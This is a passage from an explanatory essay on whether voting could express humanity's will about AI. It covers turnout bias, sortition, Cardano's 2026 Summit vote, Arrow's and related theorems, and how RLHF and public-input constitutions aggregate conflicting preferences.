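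Proof of Humanity didn't strictly follow "one person, one vote" either. A delegate had one vote plus the square root of the number of votes delegated to them. A delegate with 16 supporters therefore had 1 + 4 = 5 votes, whereas the same 17 people would have had 17 votes if they had all voted directly. This limited the power of delegates, but it also gave less weight to people who delegated because they didn't have time to vote.

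### Equal votes, unequal turnout

Even if everyone had exactly one vote, the result could misrepresent the population. Suppose opinion on a proposal is evenly split, but 20% of supporters vote and only 10% of opponents do. In a population of 1,000, that produces 100 votes in favour and 50 against, or 67% support. Support is still 67% among 5.8 billion adults, with 580 million votes in favour and 290 million against.

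Higher turnout doesn't reduce this error unless supporters and opponents vote at more similar rates. If participation tripled to 60% of supporters and 30% of opponents, with one vote each, the proposal would still get 67%, which is 17 points above its support in the population.

A random sample has a different kind of error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For an evenly split population, the usual 95% margin of error is

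1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where *n* is the number of people in the sample. With 1,000 people this comes to about 3 points, so 19 out of 20 such samples would put support between roughly 47% and 53%. The size of the population makes almost no difference. A thousand people chosen at random could therefore be a better guide to humanity's opinion than 870 million volunteers.

Before the 1936 presidential election, an American magazine, *The Literary Digest*, posted about ten million ballots, and more than two million people returned them. About 43% of the returned ballots were for Franklin Roosevelt, but he won the election with about 61% of the vote. The magazine's mailing lists over-represented better-off people, and those who replied differed from those who didn't.

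Pollsters often correct for uneven participation by giving extra weight to underrepresented groups. If young people are half as common among voters as in the population, each young voter counts double. This works only if young voters think like young non-voters, and it conflicts with one person, one vote. It also requires knowing voters' ages, which a system like World ID is designed not to reveal. A DAO could ask voters for their ages, but it would then have to check or trust the answers.

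Turnout would probably be uneven in a vote on AI. Software developers who use AI every day, and people who think it might kill them, have more reason to vote than people who have barely heard of it. That may be acceptable if the vote is meant to measure concern, but not if someone announces the result as the opinion of humanity.

### Choosing voters by lot

Sortition, the random selection of decision-makers from the population, is meant to avoid this problem by inviting people instead of waiting for volunteers. Ireland used it to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The Citizens' Assembly that began work in 2016 had 99 members of the public and a judge as chair. A polling company recruited the 99 members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region.

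They spent five weekends on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women with personal experience before voting by secret ballot. Of those voting, 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, though they differed on time limits. A parliamentary committee examined the Assembly's recommendations, and in May 2018 the whole electorate voted on removing the ban, with 66.4% in favour.

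The similar percentages are encouraging but don't prove much about the sample's accuracy. The two votes asked different questions, and a purely random sample of 99 has a margin of error of about 10 points. The members had also studied the subject in a way most voters hadn't. Still, some commentators had dismissed the Assembly as far more liberal than the country, which was hard to believe after the referendum.

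Sortition doesn't remove self-selection entirely, because people can decline the invitation. Those who give up several weekends to discuss public policy may differ from those who won't, even if their ages and regions match. Recruiters can also bypass random selection. In early 2018, the Irish organizers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts, all of whom had joined after the votes on abortion.

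The organizers of a worldwide assembly would need something to draw names from. If they used World ID, a random sample would represent only World ID holders, and a person with ten fake accounts would be ten times as likely to be picked. It would be better to choose places in proportion to their population, then households, and then one person in each. Organizers could check the identity of 1,000 people in person without scanning everyone else's irises, provide interpreters and internet access, and pay members for their time. The Global Assembly on the climate crisis tried something similar in 2021, choosing locations by lottery and then recruiting 100 members through local organizations.

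However, a small assembly is easier to corrupt. In a group of 1,000 that splits 51% to 49%, switching 11 votes reverses the result, so it matters whether outsiders can find out who the members are. Governments might also refuse to let their citizens take part freely.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a more basic objection, that people who weren't selected never authorized the sample to decide for them and can't vote its members out. Having had an equal chance of selection doesn't mean they agreed to the outcome. They also can't assume that members who resemble them would decide as they would have, because the members have heard evidence that everyone else hasn't. Lafont argues that following such an assembly's decision would amount to blind deference.

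Ireland had an answer to this because the Assembly only advised. Elected politicians decided what to do with its recommendations, and the whole electorate could reject the constitutional change. Humanity has no worldwide parliament or electorate to do the same. A DAO could let a random sample draft a proposal and then ask everybody to ratify it. But if supporters were again twice as likely to vote as opponents, an evenly divided world would still appear to approve it by two to one.

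## Can any rule combine the votes without being arbitrary?

Even if everybody voted, honestly and with equal weight, the winner could depend on how the DAO counted the ballots. Suppose 20 people are choosing what a developer should do with a new AI model. It could release the model to everyone (A), keep it private (B) or license it to approved researchers (C). Their preference profile, the list of every voter's ranking, is as follows:

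| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | B | A |

A would win under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, with 8 votes to B's 7 and C's 5. B would win a runoff against A by 12 to 8, because C drops out and its five supporters prefer B to A. C would win a Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, with 25 points to B's 19 and A's 16. C is also the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head-to-head, with 12 votes to 8 against A and 13 to 7 against B.

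Plurality is hard to defend here, since 12 of the 20 people rank A last. The choice between B and C is closer, with more people ranking B first but nobody ranking C last.

### Cardano's Summit vote

In spring 2026, the Cardano Foundation, a non-profit that helps develop the Cardano blockchain, asked for 7.8 million ada (about $2 million) from the shared treasury to hold a conference in Singapore. Representatives voted 135 to 61 in favor, with 24 abstaining, but the yes votes carried 65.21% of the stake that counted, short of the required 66.67% (The Block, *Cardano Foundation cancels 2026 summit after treasury funding vote falls just short*, 2026). *Review, discuss, vote*, by Input Output, one of Cardano's founding companies, and Intersect's *Treasury Withdrawal Actions* put the threshold at 67%, while CryptoSlate's *Cardano just canceled its 2026 Summit* puts the support at 64.61%, but the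 request failed by any of these figures.

Weighting by stake, which Crypto Valley Journal blames for the defeat, only partly explains it. CardanoCube, a site that tracks Cardano's votes, lists 2.76 billion ada in favour and 1.47 billion against, but representatives who voted no held only 743 million of the ada counted against. Another 200 million came from a standing "no confidence" option, and 529 million belonged to representatives who didn't vote. As in the committee vote, the rules in *CIP 1694*, the design document for Cardano's voting system, count not voting as a no and leave out abstentions.

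Other ways of counting the same votes would have given different results:

| Count | In favour | At a 67% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per representative, ignoring abstentions | 68.9% | Passes |
| One vote per representative, including abstentions in the total | 61.4% | Fails |
| By stake, with silence as a no (the actual rule) | 65.2% | Fails |
| By stake, ignoring silence | 74.5% | Passes |
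| By stake, with silence as a no and explicit abstentions in the total | 47.6% | Fails |

The last figure is so low because the 24 representatives who abstained held 1.57 billion ada, about twice as much as the 61 who voted no. The Foundation was among those who abstained because it didn't want to influence the outcome.

The request would also have passed if representatives with about 110 million ada had marked "abstain" instead of not voting, even though nobody's opinion of the conference would have changed. Cosmos, a family of blockchains, sets a separate quorum for participation and measures support as a share of votes, excluding abstentions.

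The result can also depend on when the votes are counted. According to Intersect, Cardano counts them at regular intervals, and voting ends at the first count where a proposal clears the 67% threshold and the constitutional committee has approved it. Opponents therefore have to keep the proposal below the threshold at every count, because supporters need to reach it only once.

About three-quarters of the stake cast for or against the conference request was in favour, but the request failed because silence counted as opposition. The Foundation accepted the defeat with the words "The Cardano community has spoken", and Crypto Valley Journal wrote that the request failed "narrowly on the collective will of the voters". Counting silence as opposition may still be sensible for shared money, because it stops a few active representatives from spending it while the rest aren't paying attention, but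 the result isn't evidence that the community opposed the conference.

### Majority rule for two options

When there are only two options, simple majority has a strong claim to be the right rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in a presentation of the proof under the same title, writes a vote for x as 1, a vote for y as −1 and indifference as 0. The rule turns the list of votes into a win for x, a win for y or a tie. The conditions are:

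- Decisiveness: every possible list of votes produces exactly one of the three results.
- Anonymity: if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and somebody moves towards x while nobody else changes, x wins.

To prove this, suppose equal numbers support x and y. If everybody reverses their vote, the numbers on each side stay the same, so by anonymity the result can't change. But by neutrality the result has to reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. If some of y's supporters then switch to x or become indifferent, x wins by positive responsiveness. The same argument works for y, so the side with more supporters always wins.

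Many DAOs break one of these conditions. Weighting by tokens breaks anonymity between people, because swapping the ballots of a large and a small holder can change the result. A two-thirds threshold breaks neutrality by favouring the status quo. A quorum can break positive responsiveness. If a proposal needs 40 ballots to be valid, it fails with 30 in favour and 5 against, but passes by 30 to 10 if five more people vote against it. Uniswap avoids this problem by counting only votes in favour towards its quorum.

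People might reasonably give up the neutrality condition and require more than a bare majority before releasing a model that nobody can recall. But then somebody has to choose the threshold, and May's theorem gives no reason to prefer 67% to 60%. The theorem also leaves out how strongly people feel, since every vote is 1, 0 or −1.

### Cycles and the order of votes

Most DAO votes are yes-or-no. OpenZeppelin's standard ballot offers for, against and abstain, and Cardano's is equivalent. This format seems to suit May's theorem, but voters then have to choose among three options through a series of yes-or-no votes, and somebody has to decide the order.

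Suppose a DAO can fund one of three projects, and its three members rank them like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majorities go round in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle. The project that enters last always wins:

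| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

Somebody who knows the rankings and controls the order can therefore choose the winner without changing anyone's mind. Members who think ahead can change the result, but it still depends on the order. If A faces B first, member 1 can foresee that A would later lose to C and vote instead for B, which then beats C and wins. If members think ahead in the same way under the other two orders, C wins under one and A under the other.

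The three members whose ideals form a triangle in *The DAO Proving Ground* were in the same position. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, in models like that one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless some policy can survive every majority challenge.

Cardano's rules make the order matter for some rival proposals even without a cycle. A proposal to amend the constitution has to cite the last amendment that took effect. If one of two rival amendments takes effect, the other's citation is out of date, and its sponsor has to submit it again. Treasury requests like the Summit's are exempt from this rule.

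An agenda-setter can also leave an option out. If nobody proposed C in the example with 20 people, B would beat A by 12 to 8, and the ballots would not show that 13 people preferred C to B. Or sponsors can combine options. The Cardano Foundation first asked for about 14 million ada to fund both the Summit and a sponsorship of another Singapore conference, and Bitcoinist's *Cardano Conference Scrapped As Community Rejects Funding Proposal* (2026) reports that this package drew about 10% support. When the sponsors split it up, the sponsorship passed and the Summit came within two points of passing. The split probably helped, but the Foundation had also cut the Summit's budget by 22%, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

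### Arrow's theorem

Head-to-head majority votes sometimes fail to produce a ranking, so it is natural to look for another rule that always succeeds. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any such rule has to give up something else. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Each voter ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and the rule has to turn their rankings into one consistent collective ranking. In particular, if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it has to rank A above C. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

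- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Pareto: if everybody ranks x above y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's strict preferences always become the group's.

Independence is the least obvious of these. In the example with 20 people, plurality ranks A above B by 8 votes to 7. If C's five supporters move C below B, B leads A by 12 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count has a similar problem. It ranks C above B by 25 points to 19. If B's seven first-choice supporters move A from third place to second, C drops to 18 points and falls below B, although everyone ranks B and C as before.

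The proof depends on groups of voters that can force a result. A group can force x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do and everyone else disagrees. By the Pareto condition, all the voters together can force any option over any other.

A group that can force the result for one pair of options can do so for every pair. Suppose group G can force x over y, and z is any third option. Suppose also that everyone in G ranks x, then y, then z, while everyone else puts y first and ranks x and z however they like. The collective ranking puts x above y because G can force it, and y above z because everyone does. It therefore puts x above z. By independence, only people's rankings of x and z can affect this result, so G can force x over z too. Similar arguments extend G's power to every pair.

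Now divide G into two smaller groups and give the voters these rankings, which form a cycle like the one above:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of G | x | y | z |
| Second part of G | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

Everyone in G ranks y above z, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts x above z, the first part of G has prevailed over everyone else. If it doesn't, z is at least level with x, so y is above x and the second part has prevailed over everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has all of G's power. Repeatedly dividing the group that has this power eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

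A DAO can satisfy the first three conditions if one holder has more than half of the tokens. Token-weighted majority voting then never cycles, because it reproduces that holder's ranking.

### Voting strategically

In the 20-person example, A wins under plurality, though C's five supporters like A least. If two of them vote for B instead, B wins by 9 to 8, which all five prefer. In a runoff, A's eight supporters have a reason to vote dishonestly, because B wins if everybody votes honestly and all eight prefer C to B. If three of them vote for C in the first round, A drops out and C beats B by 13 to 7.

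The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Suppose a rule lets each voter submit any ranking, always picks a single winner without using chance, and has at least three options that could win, depending on the rankings. Then either the rule always picks one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving a false ranking. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of ballot, so asking voters for scores instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem.

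The theorem doesn't mean that someone can manipulate every vote. A strategic voter needs to know roughly how others will vote, and in a large electorate one ballot rarely matters. Public ballots make strategic voting easier, though, and Cardano's representatives can change their votes as the totals move. Encrypted ballots, like MACI's, would hide much of the information that strategic voters need.

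A rule can avoid the problem by using chance. If a DAO drew one ballot at random and followed it, nobody would gain by lying. But in the example, A would have a 40% chance of winning even though a majority ranks it last. A simple majority vote between two options also gives voters no reason to lie, unless the result determines the options in the next vote, as member 1 showed in the cycle.

### Majorities that contradict each other

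Voters can also make judgements about whether something is true or permissible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats as a separate problem from combining preferences. The vote on refusals showed a majority accepting two reasons and rejecting the conclusion that followed from them. Three voters are enough to produce this. Suppose they agree that a model should answer a certain medical question if, and only if, it can tell the user's age and adults may have the information:

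| Voter | The model can tell the user's age | Adults may have this information | So it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a DAO voted on these as three separate proposals, perhaps months apart, it could adopt all three results without anyone noticing the contradiction.

List and Pettit proved that no rule meeting three conditions can always give a complete and consistent set of collective answers. The conditions are that the rule accepts any consistent set of answers from each voter, treats voters equally, and settles every question by the same method, using only the answers to that question.

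If the DAO voted only on the premises, voter 2, who doesn't want the model to answer, could lie and vote against the premise that it can tell the user's age. That premise would then fail two to one, and the model wouldn't answer. If the DAO instead voted only on the conclusion, this lie would be useless, but the DAO would have no agreed reason to apply to the next case.

Another option is to adopt a judgement only if *more than* two-thirds of voters accept it. If more than two-thirds accepted each premise and more than two-thirds rejected the conclusion, fewer than one-third would disagree with each of these judgements. Those three groups couldn't include everyone, so at least one voter would have to hold all three judgements, which no consistent voter does. The higher threshold therefore prevents this contradiction, but it can leave questions unanswered. In the example, each majority is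 exactly two-thirds, so the DAO would decide nothing, and whoever had set the default would decide what the model did.

### Does a popular will exist?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew on these results to argue that talk of a popular will was meaningless. He argued that reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, so an outcome reflects the rule as well as the people. Leaders can also manipulate the agenda and voters can hide their preferences, so nobody can reliably infer what people wanted from the outcome. He thought elections were valuable mainly because voters could use them to remove officials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some who follow him call government by the people's will "an incoherent illusion", while others reply that some of Arrow's conditions are unreasonable.

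The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice. He re-examined the historical cases published by Riker and others and argued that they didn't hold up. Even if people ranked options at random, most combinations of rankings wouldn't produce a cycle. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these, or 5.6%, are cycles. With a very large number of random voters, the share rises to about 9% for three options and about 25% for five. Real opinions are far from random, since people who share a culture or a party tend to rank options similarly.

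His reply is less reassuring when people vote on how to divide money, which DAOs often do. Suppose three equal members are sharing $100:

| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60 | $40 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Z | $40 | $0 | $60 |

If each member votes for whichever division gives them more money, Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, all by two to one. Any other division can also be beaten, because two members can always gain by taking the third member's share.

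Sean Ingham objects to Mackie's kind of reply in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory Even If Preference Cycles Never Occur*. His objection has force against a theory that says laws are legitimate because they express the people's will. Such a theory should give an answer whatever people want, so it can't assume that their preferences will never form a cycle.

Plurality, a runoff and the Borda count can give different results even when there is no cycle, as they do in the first example. But because cycles are rare, there is usually a Condorcet winner, which strengthens the case for electing it.

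Riker's conclusion is nevertheless too strong. If 18 of the 20 people had ranked C first, every rule in that example would have elected C, and it would be strange to deny that the group wanted C. Arrow's theorem shows only that no ranking rule meets his conditions for every set of rankings voters might submit. Some rules are still better than others. Plurality can elect an option that loses to each of the others head-to-head, as A does, and some rules never do. When the better rules agree, the result is good evidence of what the voters prefer, but when they disagree, somebody has to defend the chosen rule on other grounds, such as the importance of first choices or of broad acceptance.

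### Preferences that fit a common line

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every profile, so restricting the profiles can avoid its conclusion. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed that cycles disappear if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line, such as from permissive to strict, so that each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option.

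The first example fits this pattern. From open to closed, the options run A, C, B. Eight people have their peak at A, five at C and seven at B, so the tenth and eleventh of the 20 both favour C, which is also the Condorcet winner. If the DAO asked people for their peaks and chose the median, lying wouldn't help either. A supporter of A is already on A's side of the median, so claiming a peak nearer to B could only move the result towards B or leave it unchanged.

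The options in a vote can't always be arranged on a line. Somebody might think releasing a model to everyone or to no one is fair, but giving it to a select few is the worst choice. Policies that differ in several ways don't fit on a line either.

In 1988, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff gave a reason for a higher threshold in such cases. They assumed that moderate ideals are more common than extreme ones, in a precise mathematical sense, and that everybody votes for the option closest to their ideal. Then no proposal can get 64% of the vote against the average of everyone's ideals, however many dimensions there are. This supports a threshold near two-thirds, but not in a polarized population. In the three-member cycle, every winning majority has 67%, enough to pass a 64% threshold.

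Discussion may help people agree on what a question is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. List, Fishkin and colleagues compared rankings from before and after several deliberative polls and found that more of them tended to fit a common line afterwards. The effect was stronger on issues that had received less public attention, so a much-debated question about AI might benefit less. Discussion can also reveal dimensions that nobody had considered.

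### Adding strength of preference

Rankings leave out how much people care. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with numbers doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless one person's numbers can be compared with another's. Such comparisons make several rules possible, such as choosing the option with the highest total welfare or the one that is best for the worst-off person.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in 1955, is an argument for adding. Suppose each person chooses between gambles by comparing their expected utility, the average of their utilities for the possible outcomes weighted by the probabilities. Suppose society does the same, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

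W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant

The last assumption means that society's utility for a gamble depends only on the list of individual utilities. Mixing two gambles mixes everybody's expected utilities, and society's, in the same proportions. A function that preserves mixtures must be linear, which gives the weighted sum. If society also prefers any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

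Critics have questioned whether society should evaluate gambles as an individual would. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and count equally in the weighted sum, giving the dose to the first patient scores the same as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin is fairer. The theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that when people differ in both beliefs and values, similar conditions generally can't all be met unless one person gets all the weight. This seriously limits the theorem's use for decisions about advanced AI, since people disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

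Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices between gambles show how their utilities for different outcomes compare, but not how those utilities compare with someone else's. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves every collective decision unchanged.

The 20 voters show how much this can matter. Give each person's favourite a utility of 1, their last choice 0 and their middle choice *m*. Someone has *m* = 0.1 if they would be equally happy with their middle choice or with a 10% chance of their favourite and a 90% chance of their last choice. With equal weights, the totals are:

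A = 8, B = 7 + 5*m*, C = 5 + 15*m*

If *m* is 0.2, A, B and C each total 8. C wins if *m* is higher, and A wins if it is lower. At *m* = 0.1, for example, A has 8, B has 7.5 and C has 6.5.

But scoring everybody from 0 to 1 assumes that each person has the same amount at stake. If the eight people who favour A have only half as much at stake as the others, their weight falls to 0.5. With *m* still at 0.1, A then has 4, B has 7.5 and C has 6.1, so B wins. Nobody can tell from the rankings or from each person's choices between gambles whether those eight people have half as much at stake, so somebody has to judge that before adding up the scores.

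## What happens when public preferences are used to steer AI models?

When AI developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they combine people's conflicting judgements, though they rarely call this voting. The training applies a rule for combining them, and choices that look purely technical can change which response wins. A few developers have also asked members of the public how a model should behave. This is closer to what a DAO for humanity would do, but the companies decided how to count the answers and could ignore them.

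### Training on human feedback

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what researchers know about it as a form of collective decision. It has three main steps:

1. Annotators, often paid contractors, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every response a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
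3. The developer tunes the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will choose either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to about 73%. This makes sense if all annotators want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. But they can also disagree because they have different values, and the reward model isn't given information about who made each choice.

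Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one set of scores to many annotators' preferences ranks the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The result holds because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their average actual win rates.

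Suppose five annotators rank three responses like this:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Three of the five annotators rank A first, but B gets the highest average score. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. C averages 20%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model also puts B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that people will choose B over A about 58% of the time, but 60% of the annotators chose A.

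B may still be the right answer, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable, and that critics think this rewards blandness. A developer could reasonably want such responses from a chatbot that everyone shares. But the developer would get Borda from the standard fit without having considered the alternatives.

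The result also depends on which responses the annotators see. Suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. If the developer had left C out, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. Adding C makes B win, even though it gives people no substantively new option. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but somebody has to decide how similar responses must be before they count for less.

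The result can reverse again if developers replace the annotators' divided choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Many prominent developers do this, according to Halpern and colleagues. It produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A beats both of the others, so A now gets the highest score. Using only the majority's choice changes the voting rule, though an engineer might regard it as removing noise from the data.

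Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it too. If two of A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 50% and A would win under the standard fit.

The third step can turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose the original chatbot was equally likely to give A or B. With light tuning, B's lead of 0.3 points makes it about 1.4 times as common as A. If the tuning is ten times as strong, B becomes about 21 times as common, and A, which most annotators ranked first, almost disappears.

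The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. No standard voting rule ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less, but Ge and co-authors, whose result Halpern and colleagues explain, proved that sharing parameters can make a simplified reward model do so.

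### What comparisons leave out

Like a yes-or-no vote, a choice between two responses doesn't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The minority who need a grant could gain far more from the information than everyone else loses by reading it, but the comparisons don't measure that difference.

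Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average welfare from them, even with unlimited data. Asking each person for more comparisons can help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about the mix of preferences to pursue other goals, such as favouring broadly approved results over divisive ones.

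They also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do as well as possible in comparisons with any rival model, without reducing people's choices to scores. If one response beats all the others head-to-head, as A does, the ideal version always gives that response. If the majorities form a cycle, it chooses among the responses at random. Halpern and colleagues measure lost welfare as the ratio of the highest possible average welfare to the average welfare achieved. In the worst case, if annotators reliably choose what they prefer, this ratio is at least about twice as large under standard training as under Nash learning.

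A developer can also keep a record of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response. They tested these models on data in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A model that used the low end of each response's range did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement in this data came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles people with different values.

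Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, had already argued that developers should make these choices openly and with the help of voting theory. They also asked who the annotators should be. Developers have typically hired them through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, so these annotators are unlikely to be representative of the people a model affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing annotators the way members of citizens' assemblies are chosen, or letting the people affected elect representatives or delegate to them.

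### Asking the public directly

Constitutional AI replaces some of the annotators with a written list of principles. A model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those choices train the reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can more easily understand and debate a model's values when they are written as principles than when they come from crowdworkers' choices.

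Anthropic, which developed the method, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to let members of the public supply the principles. Anthropic announced the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), and Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the full study under the same title. OpenAI later ran a survey about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and reported it in *Collective alignment* (2025).

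| | Anthropic and partner, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US |
| Recruitment | Through a survey company, to match US adults by age, gender, income and region; only people familiar with generative AI | A varied pool of people who could read English |
| Task | Propose principles and vote on other people's | Rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
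| Rule for combining answers | Highest "group-aware consensus" | No fixed formula; researchers and AI models drafted changes from the rankings |
| Who chose the rule | The research team | OpenAI |
| What changed | A research model | Planned edits to the Model Spec |
| Binding on the company? | No | No |

### Anthropic's public constitution

Participants voted on Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on each statement. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person (the paper gives an average of 34). The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything it considered irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements.

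Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's group-aware consensus is the estimated share who agree in one group multiplied by the share who agree in the other. For example:

| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Score | Included at 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |

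(The overall figures use the group sizes in the published chart, 708 and 386 people.) *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, but a majority couldn't get a principle included if the smaller group mostly rejected it. This protects the smaller group from principles it dislikes but doesn't help it get its own included.

The cut-off of 0.723 was based on the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. At least half of the 275 statements scored below the cut-off. The researchers wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and worried that training might fail if the public one was very different. This was reasonable for an experiment, but a longer company constitution would have let in more of the public's principles.

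The rule also left some of the hardest questions unresolved. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution included neither because neither had enough support in both groups. Most statements drew broad agreement, but many were ones few people would oppose, such as "AI should be respectful".

The participants also did not fully represent US adults. The screening admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilot tests without this screening, participants submitted confused or off-topic statements. But in March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening probably excluded a large part of the population.

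The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. Raters found the two about equally helpful, but the full study reports that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution was slightly more harmless, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's earlier announcement had reported no significant difference.

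When asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, the public version explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But on political survey questions, the public version's answers matched Americans' answers less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Its constitution included repeated instructions to be impartial, and people may well want a chatbot to stay neutral even on issues where they take sides. If so, a model that follows the public's wishes for AI more closely can give answers that are less like the public's own.

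None of this shows that the model followed each principle, and the researchers had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. Anthropic also used the same practice prompts for both constitutions. It later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle that won the vote could therefore have had almost no effect on the training.

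The training also involved weights that nobody had voted on. Early versions of both models would reply to "hey" by apologizing for harmful remarks they hadn't made. Anthropic traced this to giving harmlessness too much weight relative to helpfulness, and reduced that weight. The researchers doubted they could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers. A DAO that wanted to train a model on its own constitution would need similar expertise and would have to trust the people who had it.

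The public model was a research project. Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot, continued to use a constitution written by employees.

### OpenAI's public-input work

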